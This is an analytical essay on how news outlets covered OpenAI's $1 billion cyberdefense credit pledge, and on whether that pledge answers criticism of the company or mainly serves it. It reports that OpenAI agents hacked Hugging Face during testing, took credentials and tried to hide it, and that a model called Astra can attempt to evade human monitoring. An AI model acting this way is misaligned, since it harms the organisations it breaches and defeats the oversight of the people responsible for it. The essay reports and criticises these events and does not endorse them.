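Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it had built strong protections for different age groups and wanted to work with states on industry-wide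 policy. The allegations concern OpenAI's judgement about a consumer product and have almost nothing to do with whether its models can break into a computer or help a utility defend one.

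## How news coverage linked the pledge to the safety record

OpenAI announced the pledge without mentioning the breach at Hugging Face or GPT-6 Astra, so any link to them in news coverage came from reporters. Most of those who made a link described the events side by side and left readers to connect them, which is fair as long as the events happened. One outlet wrote that worry about AI safety had led OpenAI to make the pledge, a claim that needs evidence about the company's motives. Two others passed judgement on OpenAI or its timing, which needs a supporting argument.

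### The Reuters story and its copies

Mrinmay Dey wrote the Reuters story on the day of the pledge. Five of its ten sentences deal with the breach, similar trouble at Anthropic, the two companies' planned stock listings, Astra and the August slowdown. Dey does not say that any of these led to the pledge. The opening sentence instead gives growing concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks as the background.

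Dey wrote that OpenAI had faced more scrutiny since the breach but did not say who was scrutinising it, and both quotations in the story come from OpenAI's announcement.

Reuters could have found a critic with a specific complaint in Hugging Face, the victim of the breach. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that the company wanted $100 million of computing capacity and the full execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents had done. At that point OpenAI had agreed to neither. Five weeks later OpenAI offered ten times that sum, in credits, to other organisations. Neither Dey nor The Next Web, which had published Constantin's story, compared this offer with Hugging Face's request.

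Other outlets republished the Reuters text almost word for word. The Straits Times and The Jerusalem Post, in *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*, published it within about 20 minutes of each other. The headline in Hong Kong's The Standard, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, matches The Straits Times' except for the spelling of one word, which suggests that Reuters wrote it. The Jerusalem Post's headline above the article has "growing AI safety scrutiny", so either an editor there added "growing" or the other two papers cut it. Its browser-tab title doesn't mention the scrutiny.

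Allwork.Space, a site that covers office work, ran the same Reuters text as The Straits Times under the headline *OpenAI Pledges $1 Billion To Help Critical Organizations Defend Against AI Cyberattacks* (2026). Its subheading connects the pledge to the spread of AI in workplaces, a subject that Dey's story never raises. Someone who read only the headline and subheading would have taken the pledge for a public service, whereas the top of The Straits Times' version made it look like the act of a company in trouble.

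The claim about Astra also changed slightly between copies. Dey wrote that Astra can at times "attempt to evade human monitoring", and The Jerusalem Post moved this into its subheading. An AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' page dropped the word "attempt", implying that Astra can sometimes succeed. OpenAI's safety overview supports this stronger version, but none of the copies mentions the tests behind it.

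Five outlets, including a US radio station's website, carried Dey's story. They could publish it without forming their own view of OpenAI, so the five copies are evidence of one reporter's judgement about what belonged in the story.

### What caused the pledge

The plainest causal claim is in *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International. The article opens by describing the pledge as "responding directly to rising anxieties over AI safety, autonomous threats, and malicious cyber operations", but gives no source for this. Nearly all of its facts are in the Reuters story, which it doesn't credit. It adds that the scrutiny was "regulatory" as well as public, but doesn't name a regulator.

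Part of the claim is right. OpenAI itself gave the growth of malicious cyber operations as its reason for acting. The part about AI safety is the part that lacks evidence, and there are several other explanations for the pledge:

- OpenAI had launched Daybreak in May, two months before the breach, and had already widened it twice.
- Attackers hit US water systems in July, which gave OpenAI a reason to help utilities whether or not its own models had misbehaved.
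- Anthropic had made a similar offer in April. TechBriefly (2026) described Daybreak at its launch as an attempt to compete with it.
- Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Cyber Daily's *OpenAI pledges US$1bn to protect critical infrastructure with frontier AI capabilities* (2026) used the water attacks and Anthropic's offer as background and did not mention the breach.

In an open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI and its co-signatories asked the developers of the most advanced AI to give under-resourced infrastructure operators access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. A week later OpenAI pledged most of this, with credits in place of funding. The letter may have led to the pledge, but OpenAI may well have planned the two together and published the letter first.

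The breach could still have been one motive among several. OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities up to $1 million, a thousandth of the new pledge, and embarrassment over the breach might well have made it more generous than it had planned. Showing this would take testimony or documents from inside OpenAI, and The News International cited neither.

Axios was more careful in its preview, writing that the announcement came "as OpenAI responds to security concerns surrounding its models" after the breach. A reader could take the pledge to be part of that response, but Axios didn't quite say so. It also wrote that the breach and the attacks on water systems had raised serious concerns about how vulnerable utilities are to future AI-enabled attacks.

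Used this way, the breach is an argument for the pledge. If models under test could get deep into a technology company's systems, a water utility with one IT technician has good reason to want help. In Dey's story, the same breach counts against the company offering the help. Both uses are reasonable, so an outlet's mention of the breach doesn't show whether it viewed the pledge favorably.

A headline can also imply a cause that the article does not support. Crowdfund Insider's headline was *OpenAI Commits $1B to Frontline Cyber Defense After Models Surface Zero-Day Flaws*. Zero-day flaws are ones the software maker doesn't yet know about, and the article reports that OpenAI's specialised cyber models had found some in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The only connection it draws to the pledge is that the timing followed months of public discussion about such abilities.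 The article also describes Astra as an upcoming model that might have critical cyber capabilities, but by the day of the pledge OpenAI had classed Astra as having them and was releasing it.

### Who judged the company

The Next Web went furthest in linking the pledge to OpenAI's safety record. It called the timing "the part that invites questions" because OpenAI had paused one model over cyber risk, shipped another that it had trained to refuse less, and then announced its largest defensive commitment alongside its most capable release. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both had share sales ahead, which gave them an interest in showing investors visible guardrails, and that the subsidy would put OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking.

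The point about investors is the strongest of these. Reuters had mentioned the planned listings without comment, and The Next Web explained why they might matter. Whatever its motives were, OpenAI has an interest in how investors see the pledge, since a company can do something useful and also benefit from being seen to do it.

The remark about refusals is easier to misread. The model trained to refuse less was presumably GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, but readers could think the remark is about Astra, which was stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests.

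"Invites questions" is also cautious, since The Next Web didn't spell out the questions or accuse OpenAI of making the pledge to distract from the breach. Releasing a dangerous model and helping defenders on the same day looks calculated, and OpenAI did choose both dates. But the same schedule would suit a company that expected the release to increase the risk and wanted defenders to have help in time.

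Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*, took a milder view on his site Security Affairs. He wrote that the timing "underscores the tension" for a company whose tools can both attack and defend. He described the pledge as a public bet that getting the defensive version to more people quickly is right, but left open whether the bet was a good one. Paganini never mentioned the breach, so his argument relies only on Astra. He also understated Astra's abilities by describing the Critical threshold as the ability to give meaningful help to someone making cyberweapons, when OpenAI's definition requires a model to do the work itself.

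Cybersecurity Dive called the breach "alarming" and wrote that OpenAI faced heightened scrutiny over it, but did not judge the pledge. It described the water attacks first, and in more detail than most outlets. Suspected Iran-linked attackers had struck drinking-water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states and in many cases locked operators out of their own networks, causing several temporary water shutoffs. Opening with the attacks makes the pledge look more like a response to them than to criticism of OpenAI.

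### Reports that left the record out

Infosecurity Magazine, TechRadar, Help Net Security, Cyber Daily and Mboizi in TechRepublic mentioned neither the breach nor Astra. They kept close to OpenAI's announcement, which also omits both. Most of them write for people who buy or run security tools, and these readers mainly want to know what is on offer and how to get it.

Outlets that left out the breach varied in how they viewed OpenAI. TechRadar's headline was plainly favourable. Help Net Security was one of the more sceptical outlets, but it doubted OpenAI's figures. Infosecurity Magazine used the August letter's warning about attackers as background, rather than the breach.

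Mboizi came closest to raising the subject of safety. He described the identity checks for Daybreak and advised companies to find out what data the tools can reach, where a human must approve an action and how to verify a fix independently. He ended with a link to a report on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. OpenAI had found in tests of GPT-5.6 that such attacks succeeded more often when the model was working as an agent. For a utility about to let a model read its old code, information about prompt injection is arguably more useful than another account of Hugging Face.

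Axios named both the breach and Astra in its preview, but its report on the announcement itself mentioned neither. The report's "Reality check" paragraph was about the shortage of skilled workers at utilities. Someone who read only the report could have wrongly concluded that Axios saw no connection between the pledge and OpenAI's safety record.

### How the coverage divides

| Outlet or reporter | Names the breach | Names Astra | How it links them to the pledge |
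|---|---|---|---|
| Dey for Reuters, in five copies | Yes | Yes | Side by side |
| Axios, preview | Yes | Yes | Side by side, with a hint of cause |
| Cybersecurity Dive | Yes | No | Side by side |
| The News International | Yes | Yes | Cause |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Judgement of OpenAI |
| Paganini | No | Yes | Judgement of the timing |
| Crowdfund Insider | No | Yes | Side by side, with a hint of cause in the headline |
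| Axios, report | No | No | None |
| Infosecurity Magazine, TechRadar, Help Net Security, Cyber Daily and Mboizi | No | No | None |

Nine of 16 outlets named the breach, counting every outlet separately and Axios once. Counting the five copies of Dey's story as one reduces that to five of 12. The News International drew so heavily on the same facts that it arguably shouldn't count separately, which leaves four of 11. The Next Web also relied on Reuters, at least for the news that Astra had come out that day, but it made its own argument.

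Most of the newsrooms that wrote their own stories about the pledge didn't mention the safety scandal, but a reader who searched for news of the pledge could easily have concluded that most of the press saw it as a response to the scandal.

Coverage from a dozen English-language newsrooms can't show what the public thought of the pledge. The totals can't either, because they give a small trade site the same weight as a national newspaper. None of these outlets quoted anyone from a water utility or community bank, and finding out what people there thought of the offer would take a survey.

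Very few news reports quoted anybody outside OpenAI. Cybersecurity Dive spoke to Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security, which is running the pilot with OpenAI, and Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose sector was also due to work with OpenAI. Mboizi quoted an executive at Zscaler, a security firm that already used Daybreak. All three had reason to welcome the programme, and the critical remarks came from the reporters.

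The articles were also early, with all the dated ones appearing by 7 September. Paganini, Cyber Daily and Mboizi published after Reuters revealed the incident on the German programming wiki, but none mentioned it.

### Errors and discrepancies

Reuters, The Next Web and The News International described the breach as the work of a single OpenAI agent that tried to hide what it had done. Cybersecurity Dive, closer to OpenAI's own account, described two models and hundreds of agents communicating with one another. The single-agent version makes the breach sound like a freak accident rather than the failure of supervision that hundreds of agents sharing messages would suggest.

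The three outlets also left out that OpenAI had publicly identified its own models as the intruders. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* based its July story on that disclosure, in which the company referred to "an unprecedented cyber incident". Readers who first learned of the breach from the September coverage were told about an attempt to hide it but not about the disclosure.

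The Next Web made the most consequential mistake about the pledge. It wrote that the pilot with MS-ISAC would start that week and train defenders in more than 40 states. In OpenAI's announcement, the figure is 40 states and the District of Columbia, and it describes attendance at a meeting of utilities. OpenAI gave no start date for the pilot and mentioned only "an initial group" of defenders. The error made a trial of unknown size sound like something close to a national programme, and it appeared in the article that was most critical of OpenAI.

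Cybersecurity Dive may have made a similar mistake in reporting that the pilot lasts six months, since that is OpenAI's target for using up the credits. But the reporter had interviewed Calkin, who would know, so the figure could be correct even though neither partner's announcement includes it.

Three outlets gave wrong or misleading details about MS-ISAC. TechRadar misspelled its initials. Cyber Daily's wording suggests that OpenAI would set up a pilot for a new centre, but the centre already exists and is OpenAI's partner. Paganini called the centre federally supported, though the government had ended its cooperative agreement with the centre's parent organisation the year before.

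TechRadar also wrote that Daybreak Red has "almost no safeguards". The description is roughly true of the model but leaves out OpenAI's checks on the people who use it.

Paganini wrote that Daybreak launched in June, while Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar said May. TechBriefly's report of the launch is dated 12 May, so May is correct. Paganini was probably thinking of the June expansion.

Autobound (2026), a service that alerts salespeople to companies with money to spend, reposted the opening of The Register's story, which correctly described the pledge as credits. But Autobound filed the pledge under "Grant".

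Reuters and Infosecurity Magazine reported that more than 100 companies had signed the August letter, while OpenAI counted more than 150 organisations. The difference is probably harmless, because some signatories may not be companies and others may have signed late. Paganini wrongly reported that the 150 organisations had supported the announcement of the pledge, when they had supported the letter a week earlier. The signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, so his version would mean that OpenAI's main competitors had endorsed a subsidy for OpenAI's products.

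## Whether the pledge answers the criticism of OpenAI

A sceptical reader of this coverage could argue that the pledge does nothing about the behaviour people were criticising, or that it mainly helps OpenAI. Critics have made many of the individual points, but the full arguments numbered below are reconstructions.

### Whether it addresses the complaint

1. OpenAI's models add to the danger facing utilities, banks and other organisations that depend on software.
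2. Helping outside defenders doesn't make those models behave any better.
3. The main complaint against OpenAI is about how its models behave and how the company supervises them.
4. So the pledge leaves the main complaint standing.

Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) comes close to making the claim about danger. The consumer advocacy group wrote after the Hugging Face breach that companies were running risky tests of powerful models without legally enforceable standards. It asked Congress to ensure that the resulting risks do not fall mainly on the public, other organisations or critical infrastructure. OpenAI concedes part of this. Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window*, an August blog post, that the breach showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its own models.

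No one stands out as arguing that helping defenders leaves the models unchanged, perhaps because the claim is hard to dispute. When the water utility's technician installs a patch, that does not change the model OpenAI is testing.

The main complaint appears in letters from members of Congress. The day before the pledge, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's reply to his earlier questions was insufficient. He listed nine unresolved issues, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the credentials they took, and whether the company would commit to guardrails that prevent this from happening again.

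Senator Blumenthal asked seven questions in a letter his office published six days after the pledge. He asked why OpenAI had released Astra when it knew the model was harder to monitor, and what part the board's safety committee had played in investigating the breach. None of Casar's or Blumenthal's questions is about helping outside defenders, and Blumenthal did not mention the pledge.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 8 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and that he gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

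Researchers had also wanted information. Fortune reported in July that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had posted a list of 13 questions to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. Access to Daybreak could not have answered these questions, but OpenAI's technical report later answered some of them.

Blumenthal and Public Citizen also wanted outside checks with legal force. Blumenthal used his letter to promote his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he said would require independent audits. The pledge is voluntary, and OpenAI sets its terms.

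### Misuse, misalignment and judgement

The pledge addresses misuse more than it addresses the other criticisms. Suppose a criminal asks an AI model for help changing the pump settings at the small-town water utility. If the technician has already added the missing login check, that attack fails, whichever company made the model.

Vetted access also answers one complaint about guardrails. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman that users can get around the guardrails meant to prevent misuse, and that the guardrails can stop defenders from using the models. Hugging Face had just run into the second problem. Daybreak Blue addresses that problem, and the credits make Blue affordable for more defenders.

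But wider access doesn't address the first half of Ogles' complaint, and it could make misuse slightly easier. An intruder might steal any of the new Daybreak accounts, and small organisations are often bad at protecting accounts. The risk is probably modest for Daybreak Blue, which is barely more permissive than the ordinary product. It would be larger if many small organisations got Daybreak Red.

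The pledge has much less to do with models that exceed their instructions. It could limit the damage they do, since repairing a flaw keeps out a rogue AI agent as well as a criminal. That partly answers Hawley, who asked what might happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. But the pledge does not make such an attack less likely to start. Hawley also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", and the pledge does not settle that for a utility that accepts credits.

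The pledge is at most weak evidence about OpenAI's judgement. A company that offers help to vulnerable organisations may be taking the risks seriously, but it may still be slow to act on its own alerts, as OpenAI was in June and July. Outsiders can't tell from a subsidy whether OpenAI now acts faster.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have offered its pledge of $1 billion in credits as an answer to these critics. When CyberScoop asked about Hawley's letter, a spokesperson pointed to the company's investigation, its published report and its work on security and alignment.

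Brockman told journalists in July that the breach highlighted how good OpenAI's models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders ought to have those abilities, according to Fortune (2026). He asked whether defenders could use ten times as much computing power to secure software. In his blog post he treated the breach as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. Both points are reasonable, but they shift attention from OpenAI's supervision to other people's defences and don't explain why nobody stopped the test.

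### If OpenAI had held back

OpenAI's best reply is that the danger would have grown even without the company. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, its April 2026 policy paper, predicted that AI with advanced cyber skills would almost certainly become available around the world.

Brockman added that after OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, other companies released open-weight models only a few months behind the most advanced ones. Axios reported that rapidly improving open-weight models were raising fears that AI-enabled attacks would arrive sooner than expected. If Brockman and Axios are right, a utility would face much the same attackers whether or not OpenAI had built Astra, and would benefit from OpenAI's help.

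This is a good reply about misuse, but it is incomplete because Brockman measures the few months from the most advanced models, and OpenAI is one of the companies that keeps advancing them. The April paper itself explained that techniques spread and competitors adapt, so OpenAI's progress probably brings forward the day when anyone can download a model with the same skills. The Next Web hinted at this when it observed that OpenAI's warning about increasingly capable models was partly a statement about an industry OpenAI leads. Nobody has shown how much earlier the danger arrives because of OpenAI, and it could be anything from weeks to years.

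The pledge fails as a reply to the criticism about supervision. The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own test, so Casar's questions would be just as pressing if no other company had a model that raised concern.

The argument that the pledge misses the main complaint is therefore right about misalignment and OpenAI's judgement, but mostly wrong about misuse. It is a reason for investors and legislators not to treat the pledge as proof that OpenAI's models are safer, but not a reason for a water utility to refuse the credits.

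### Whether it serves OpenAI

1. The pledge places OpenAI's models inside utilities and banks.
2. Some of those organisations will come to depend on the models and will pay for them when the credits run out.
3. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and the pledge helps it to look responsible.
4. So the pledge serves OpenAI.

The Next Web made the points about placement and the share sale. The clearest source for the point about dependence is the AI news site AInauten, which is a weak source. *OpenAI unveils plan to protect critical services from AI cyberattacks* welcomed the subsidy but objected that critical infrastructure would tie itself to a single vendor. Another AInauten post warned that an organisation in that position has less bargaining power later. Neither post cites a security expert. Blumenthal accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit first, but he was writing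 about changes to Astra.

The Next Web writes that the subsidy "installs OpenAI’s models inside the systems that run water treatment", which overstates what a typical recipient would do. In the tank program example, a model reads the code and tests a fix on a copy, and the pumps run without the model. OpenAI gains a role in the utility's security work and potentially a customer.

The recipients differ in how valuable they could be as customers. OpenAI would have chosen better prospects than volunteer software maintainers and rural water systems if it had wanted only future sales. But state governments, large power companies and regional banks could spend far more, and the discounted government terms give public bodies an easy way to continue as paying customers.

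Electric utilities also matter to OpenAI because its data centres need power. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes a scheme, launched in November, to work with utilities and regulators so that the company's future computing campuses use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Altman reportedly met utility executives in Colorado Springs in September. A power company at such a meeting could be both a candidate for cyber credits and a supplier that OpenAI needs.

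The share sale is a plausible motive for the pledge, but the pledge's benefit to the sale is easy to exaggerate. Credits that OpenAI gives away bring in no revenue, though they could increase the number of organisations using Daybreak and reassure investors. But if a water utility installed a faulty patch from Daybreak that cut off supply, the bad publicity would leave the share offering worse off than if OpenAI had made no pledge. The listing therefore also gives OpenAI a reason to run the programme carefully.

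Profiting from the pledge wouldn't make OpenAI's help less useful, just as vaccines work even though pharmaceutical companies profit from them. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Errol Weiss, of the health sector's information-sharing centre, as saying that subsidised access could bring essential security to the "last mile", where hospitals and other health organisations need it most. Weiss isn't neutral, but he may still be right about what hospitals lack.

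OpenAI's interests differ from a utility's in two ways. OpenAI wants recipients to use up the credits within six months, while a utility wants fewer flaws, and twenty tested fixes are worth more to it than hundreds of unchecked findings. OpenAI also gains if it is hard to switch suppliers, which is against the utility's interest. The company could have eased this second conflict by publishing what recipients would pay after the credits end, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. OpenAI's announcement did not include this price or explain what would happen to recipients' data or how they could move to another supplier. OpenAI's general customer terms may answer some of these questions.

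### What dependence would involve

Regulators have begun to worry about a broader version of this problem. According to a report listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency". This risk has several parts for a recipient of Daybreak credits.

A utility that wanted a single search of an old program could let its credits lapse in March and lose little, because the flaws its technician had fixed would stay fixed. A utility becomes dependent on Daybreak when it replaces some of its ordinary security work with regular Daybreak checks, which is how OpenAI recommends that organisations use the models.

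If the utility ran 20 jobs a month on Daybreak Blue, at the $60 a job estimated earlier, it would pay $14,400 a year after the credits ran out. A town-owned utility that qualified for the government discount would pay $7,200. But if OpenAI moved Daybreak Blue to Astra at Astra's September price, the same jobs would cost $36,000 a year before any discount. That is still less than an engineer's salary, but a small utility that had planned for $14,400 might have to stop using it.

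Searching the tank program for flaws gives OpenAI the utility's code and produces a list of ways to break in. In its April paper, OpenAI described monitoring use as it happens and afterwards to catch misuse, so it presumably keeps some of this material for a time.

A recipient has to trust OpenAI to protect that material as well as use it properly. If thousands of organisations joined, one company could hold descriptions of unrepaired flaws at utilities across the country, which would be very valuable to an intruder. OpenAI reported that the July breach did not affect customers' data, but a utility would still be right to ask how long OpenAI keeps the findings and whether it will delete them on request.

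The April paper also lists what OpenAI may do if risks rise: cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or, where it finds abuse, remove access altogether. A programme that gives out powerful cyber tools needs these controls, but they could still hurt an honest user. If an intruder stole the technician's account, OpenAI would have good reason to block it, possibly during the attack that the technician was trying to stop. A utility that has kept another way of examining its systems would cope better with the loss of access.

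A utility that switched from OpenAI to another company's model could move its code and reports of flaws without much trouble, because they are mostly ordinary text. Getting approval from the new supplier, learning its tools and rebuilding any automatic checks would take longer, and a single technician might lose weeks to it. The utility would have no expensive equipment to replace.

In his blog post, Brockman told defenders that there were plenty of competitors to evaluate, and that the choice of tool mattered less than getting a capable one quickly. He also described asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, moving the site from Amazon's hosting service to Cloudflare's in the process. The example suggests that AI agents could make it cheaper to change suppliers, including suppliers of AI. But a simple personal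 site is much easier to move than a utility's security checks, and a manager might not want an agent to change the utility's suppliers while fixing something else.

### Buying through a partner

OpenAI acknowledged in its April paper that many small utilities, hospitals and school districts could not operate such models themselves. It planned to reach them through intermediaries, including security vendors and firms that run security for other organisations. The partner products announced with the pledge fit that plan. Help Net Security noted that they put the models inside tools defenders already run.

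A partner could make a utility less dependent on OpenAI. A security firm whose product worked with models from several companies could replace OpenAI's when the price rose or a better model appeared, and the utility might never notice. A firm with hundreds of customers would also have more bargaining power than a town with one technician.

A partner could equally make the dependence worse. The utility would then rely on both the security firm and OpenAI, and could pay more if either raised its prices. Because the partner holds the access to the model, a utility that left the partner could lose the model too and have to apply for its own approval. The utility might also find it harder to learn where its data had gone. Much depends on the contract, particularly on whether the product works with another company's model and whether the utility can keep its findings when it leaves.

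## The case that subsidised access helps

A pledge that benefits OpenAI can still make a water utility safer. The argument for this has four steps. AI makes attacks cheaper, so small organisations that were once not worth attacking become targets. AI also makes it cheaper to find and repair weaknesses before an intruder uses them. Small organisations can't pay for that work. The market doesn't correct this, because a utility decides how much to spend on security while its customers bear most of the cost of an outage. If all four steps hold, a subsidy pays for repairs that would not otherwise happen.

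OpenAI and its partners have publicly argued for the first three steps. The fourth is a reconstruction, but OpenAI and its co-signatories came close to stating it in their August letter, when they asked governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that can't afford it.

### Cheaper attacks

Brian Calkin, chief technology and innovation officer at the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers once needed skill and time to scan for weaknesses and automate an attack, but "the barrier to entry has been lowered with the advent of AI". He described state and local governments as "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country".

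Calkin's centre runs the MS-ISAC pilot with OpenAI, so he has a stake in the programme. He is also well placed to know what attackers are doing. But he gave no figures, and he described the threat without showing that Daybreak is the right response to it.

The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for this step than anything supporters said. OpenAI's agents got deep into the company's systems within hours, with nobody directing them. A criminal with a model that good would need far less skill than before.

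The July attacks on water systems are less informative about AI. EPA, the federal environmental regulator, says attacks have hit more than 100 drinking-water and wastewater systems across 12 states this year, but Cybersecurity Dive did not report that the attackers had used AI. If they did not, small utilities already needed help defending against attacks made without it.

### The defender's window

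OpenAI is hurrying because of the defender's window, the period when defenders have access to better models than attackers do. Suppose that next summer anyone will be able to download a model as good as the one an approved utility can use today. If a technician at the utility finds and repairs the missing login check in the tank program this winter, an attacker using the new model won't find that flaw. If the technician waits until summer, an attacker could find it first.

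In the open letter of 27 August, OpenAI and its co-signatories wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common and sophisticated within months, and asked every organisation to prioritise this work over everything except critical business operations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare.

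The letter contains no evidence for that timing. Many signatories sell AI or security products and would gain from a surge in spending on either. But the forecast has some basis, since Brockman had pointed to open-weight models only a few months behind the most advanced ones.

When Brockman announced the pledge, he said he had spent a couple of weeks talking to chief information security officers, according to a Register story that Autobound reposted in part. He said their median response was that we might be heading for a world where "critical infrastructure outages are just a way of life". He gave the example of a city losing its water for a week, which he called "quite scary".

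Brockman was reporting other people's fears, and he included the word "might". He didn't say how many people he had asked. Security chiefs who discuss the future with OpenAI's president probably work mostly for large companies, and they may be more worried about AI than their peers. His remark is reasonable evidence that some well-informed people are alarmed, but it doesn't show how likely the outages are.

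Defenders may also have more than one window, because if open-weight models stay a few months behind, defenders will have a similar lead next year, with newer models on both sides. The first search of an old system is still the most urgent, because it can clear out weaknesses built up over many years. But a later model will probably find flaws that today's model missed, so the utility would need to search again after March, when OpenAI expects recipients to have used up the credits. The argument for the window therefore supports lasting access at least as well as it supports a six-month rush.

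### Whether small organisations can't pay

Few people dispute that small utilities are short of money for security. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reported that many water utilities lack the funds and in-house specialists that larger operators rely on, and that small and rural systems are particularly exposed.

Errol Weiss, chief security officer at the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, described a similar need in health care when he spoke to Cybersecurity Dive about reaching the "last mile". His sector was due to work with OpenAI, though Cybersecurity Dive did not say what role his organisation would have. His comment appeared with the news of the pledge, before any hospital could have used the credits, so it is a judgement about what hospitals need. OpenAI did not include hospitals on its priority list, but it mentioned health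 systems elsewhere in the announcement, and many American hospitals could apply as nonprofits.

However, OpenAI's own prices make the third step less convincing. At the $60 a job estimated earlier, a search of the tank program would probably cost less than the technician earns in a day. Most utilities could afford that but not the rest of a security programme, especially the staff, whom credits don't pay for.

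Free access could still make a difference to several kinds of applicant:

- A utility manager who has to ask a board for any new spending, and who can't say in advance whether the bill will be $60 or $6,000, may never ask.
- A state government or regional bank has far more code than a small town, so the price of searching it all could be a real obstacle.
- Volunteers who maintain open-source software often have no budget at all.

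OpenAI may already have the data to show how much price matters. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reports that OpenAI asks organisations applying whether they need Daybreak access, funding or both. If most ticked only "access", the main obstacle was getting approved, which OpenAI could have fixed without a subsidy. OpenAI does not appear to have published the answers.

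Another doubt comes from the August letter, in which OpenAI and the other signatories advised organisations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and keep the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. A missing login check is not a hard problem, and a cheap model might well find it. Supporters could reply that a technician doesn't know in advance which flaws are hard to find, and would rather use a good model on everything. That is fair where the credits are free, but some of the $1 billion will then pay for searches that a cheaper product could have done.

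### The gap the market leaves

The fourth step works best for open-source software. OpenAI cites an estimate that 70–90% of modern software is open source, yet small teams with little time or money maintain many of the critical projects. A company that uses a free component has little reason to pay for its security when every other user would benefit too. Repairing a widely used component protects everyone who installs the update, rather than the one town served by the tank program, so a dollar of credit could do much more good with a maintainer than with a utility.

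Other organisations have also begun to help utilities with cybersecurity. The White House and the state of Texas are running a pilot to protect local water systems, which Axios reported federal officials had been developing for months before the suspected Iranian attacks. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a foundation that the consulting firm Accenture, the security firm Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, set up in October. The three organisations will offer free software, hardware, installation and training to as many as 500 utilities with annual revenue below $100 million. By their count, 97% of American utilities are under that limit.

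These schemes are evidence that the market had left a gap, since there would be little reason to give away what customers were already buying. They also mean that OpenAI can't attribute every improvement at a utility with Daybreak credits to its own pledge. The foundation's funding comes to about $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled. That is less than half of the $50,000 each organisation would get if the billion were split equally among 20,000, but it covers equipment and people to install it.

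Tatyana Bolton, cybersecurity lead at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, told The Register that it was "excellent" to see OpenAI commit resources to operational technology as well as office systems, according to the text that Autobound reposted. Bolton has no stated role in the programme, which makes her praise more independent than Calkin's or Weiss's. But she credits OpenAI with more than the company promised. The term "operational technology" does not appear in the announcement, and a utility could do most of the work listed there without touching a pump controller. Bolton also said that software credits alone would not solve the underlying problems.

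### The help after the water attacks

OpenAI's offer of up to $1 million in help after the July attacks is the closest thing to a trial of the pledge. OpenAI says the teams that used this help developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water systems kept running. Help Net Security repeated this without attributing it to the company.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it answers one serious worry. Operators are afraid that a repair will stop the water, and here the teams apparently made repairs without doing so. But the description leaves out almost everything needed to judge how much the help achieved:

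- **How many utilities took part.** It could have been two or fifty.
- **What they found.** A page that lets any visitor change a pump setting is an emergency. An outdated component on an isolated office machine can usually wait.
- **Whether the flaws had anything to do with the attacks.** A team can fix ten weaknesses and leave open the one that the attackers used.
- **What would have happened otherwise.** A utility that has just lost control of its network will get help from several directions and will make repairs with or without Daybreak.

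Even the size of the offer is uncertain. SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026) reported on 12 August that OpenAI had offered Michigan alone $1 million in credits. That may be the same $1 million, or OpenAI may have made a similar offer to each affected state, for a total of up to $12 million. If a single $1 million covered all 100 or more systems, each would have received less than $10,000. That would still pay for about 160 jobs at $60 each, so a lack of credits probably did not limit the work.

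SamSearch's entry also lists the Michigan State Police, the FBI and two state departments, a reminder that OpenAI was one helper among several.

OpenAI could use the pledge to learn more about whether subsidised access helps. If more utilities apply than it can support at once, it could choose the first group at random and, six months later, have an outside firm test both that group and the utilities still waiting. The difference in the number of serious weaknesses would be a fair measure of what the programme adds. Publishing that result would strengthen the supporters' argument more than another endorsement would.

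### Results from open-source software

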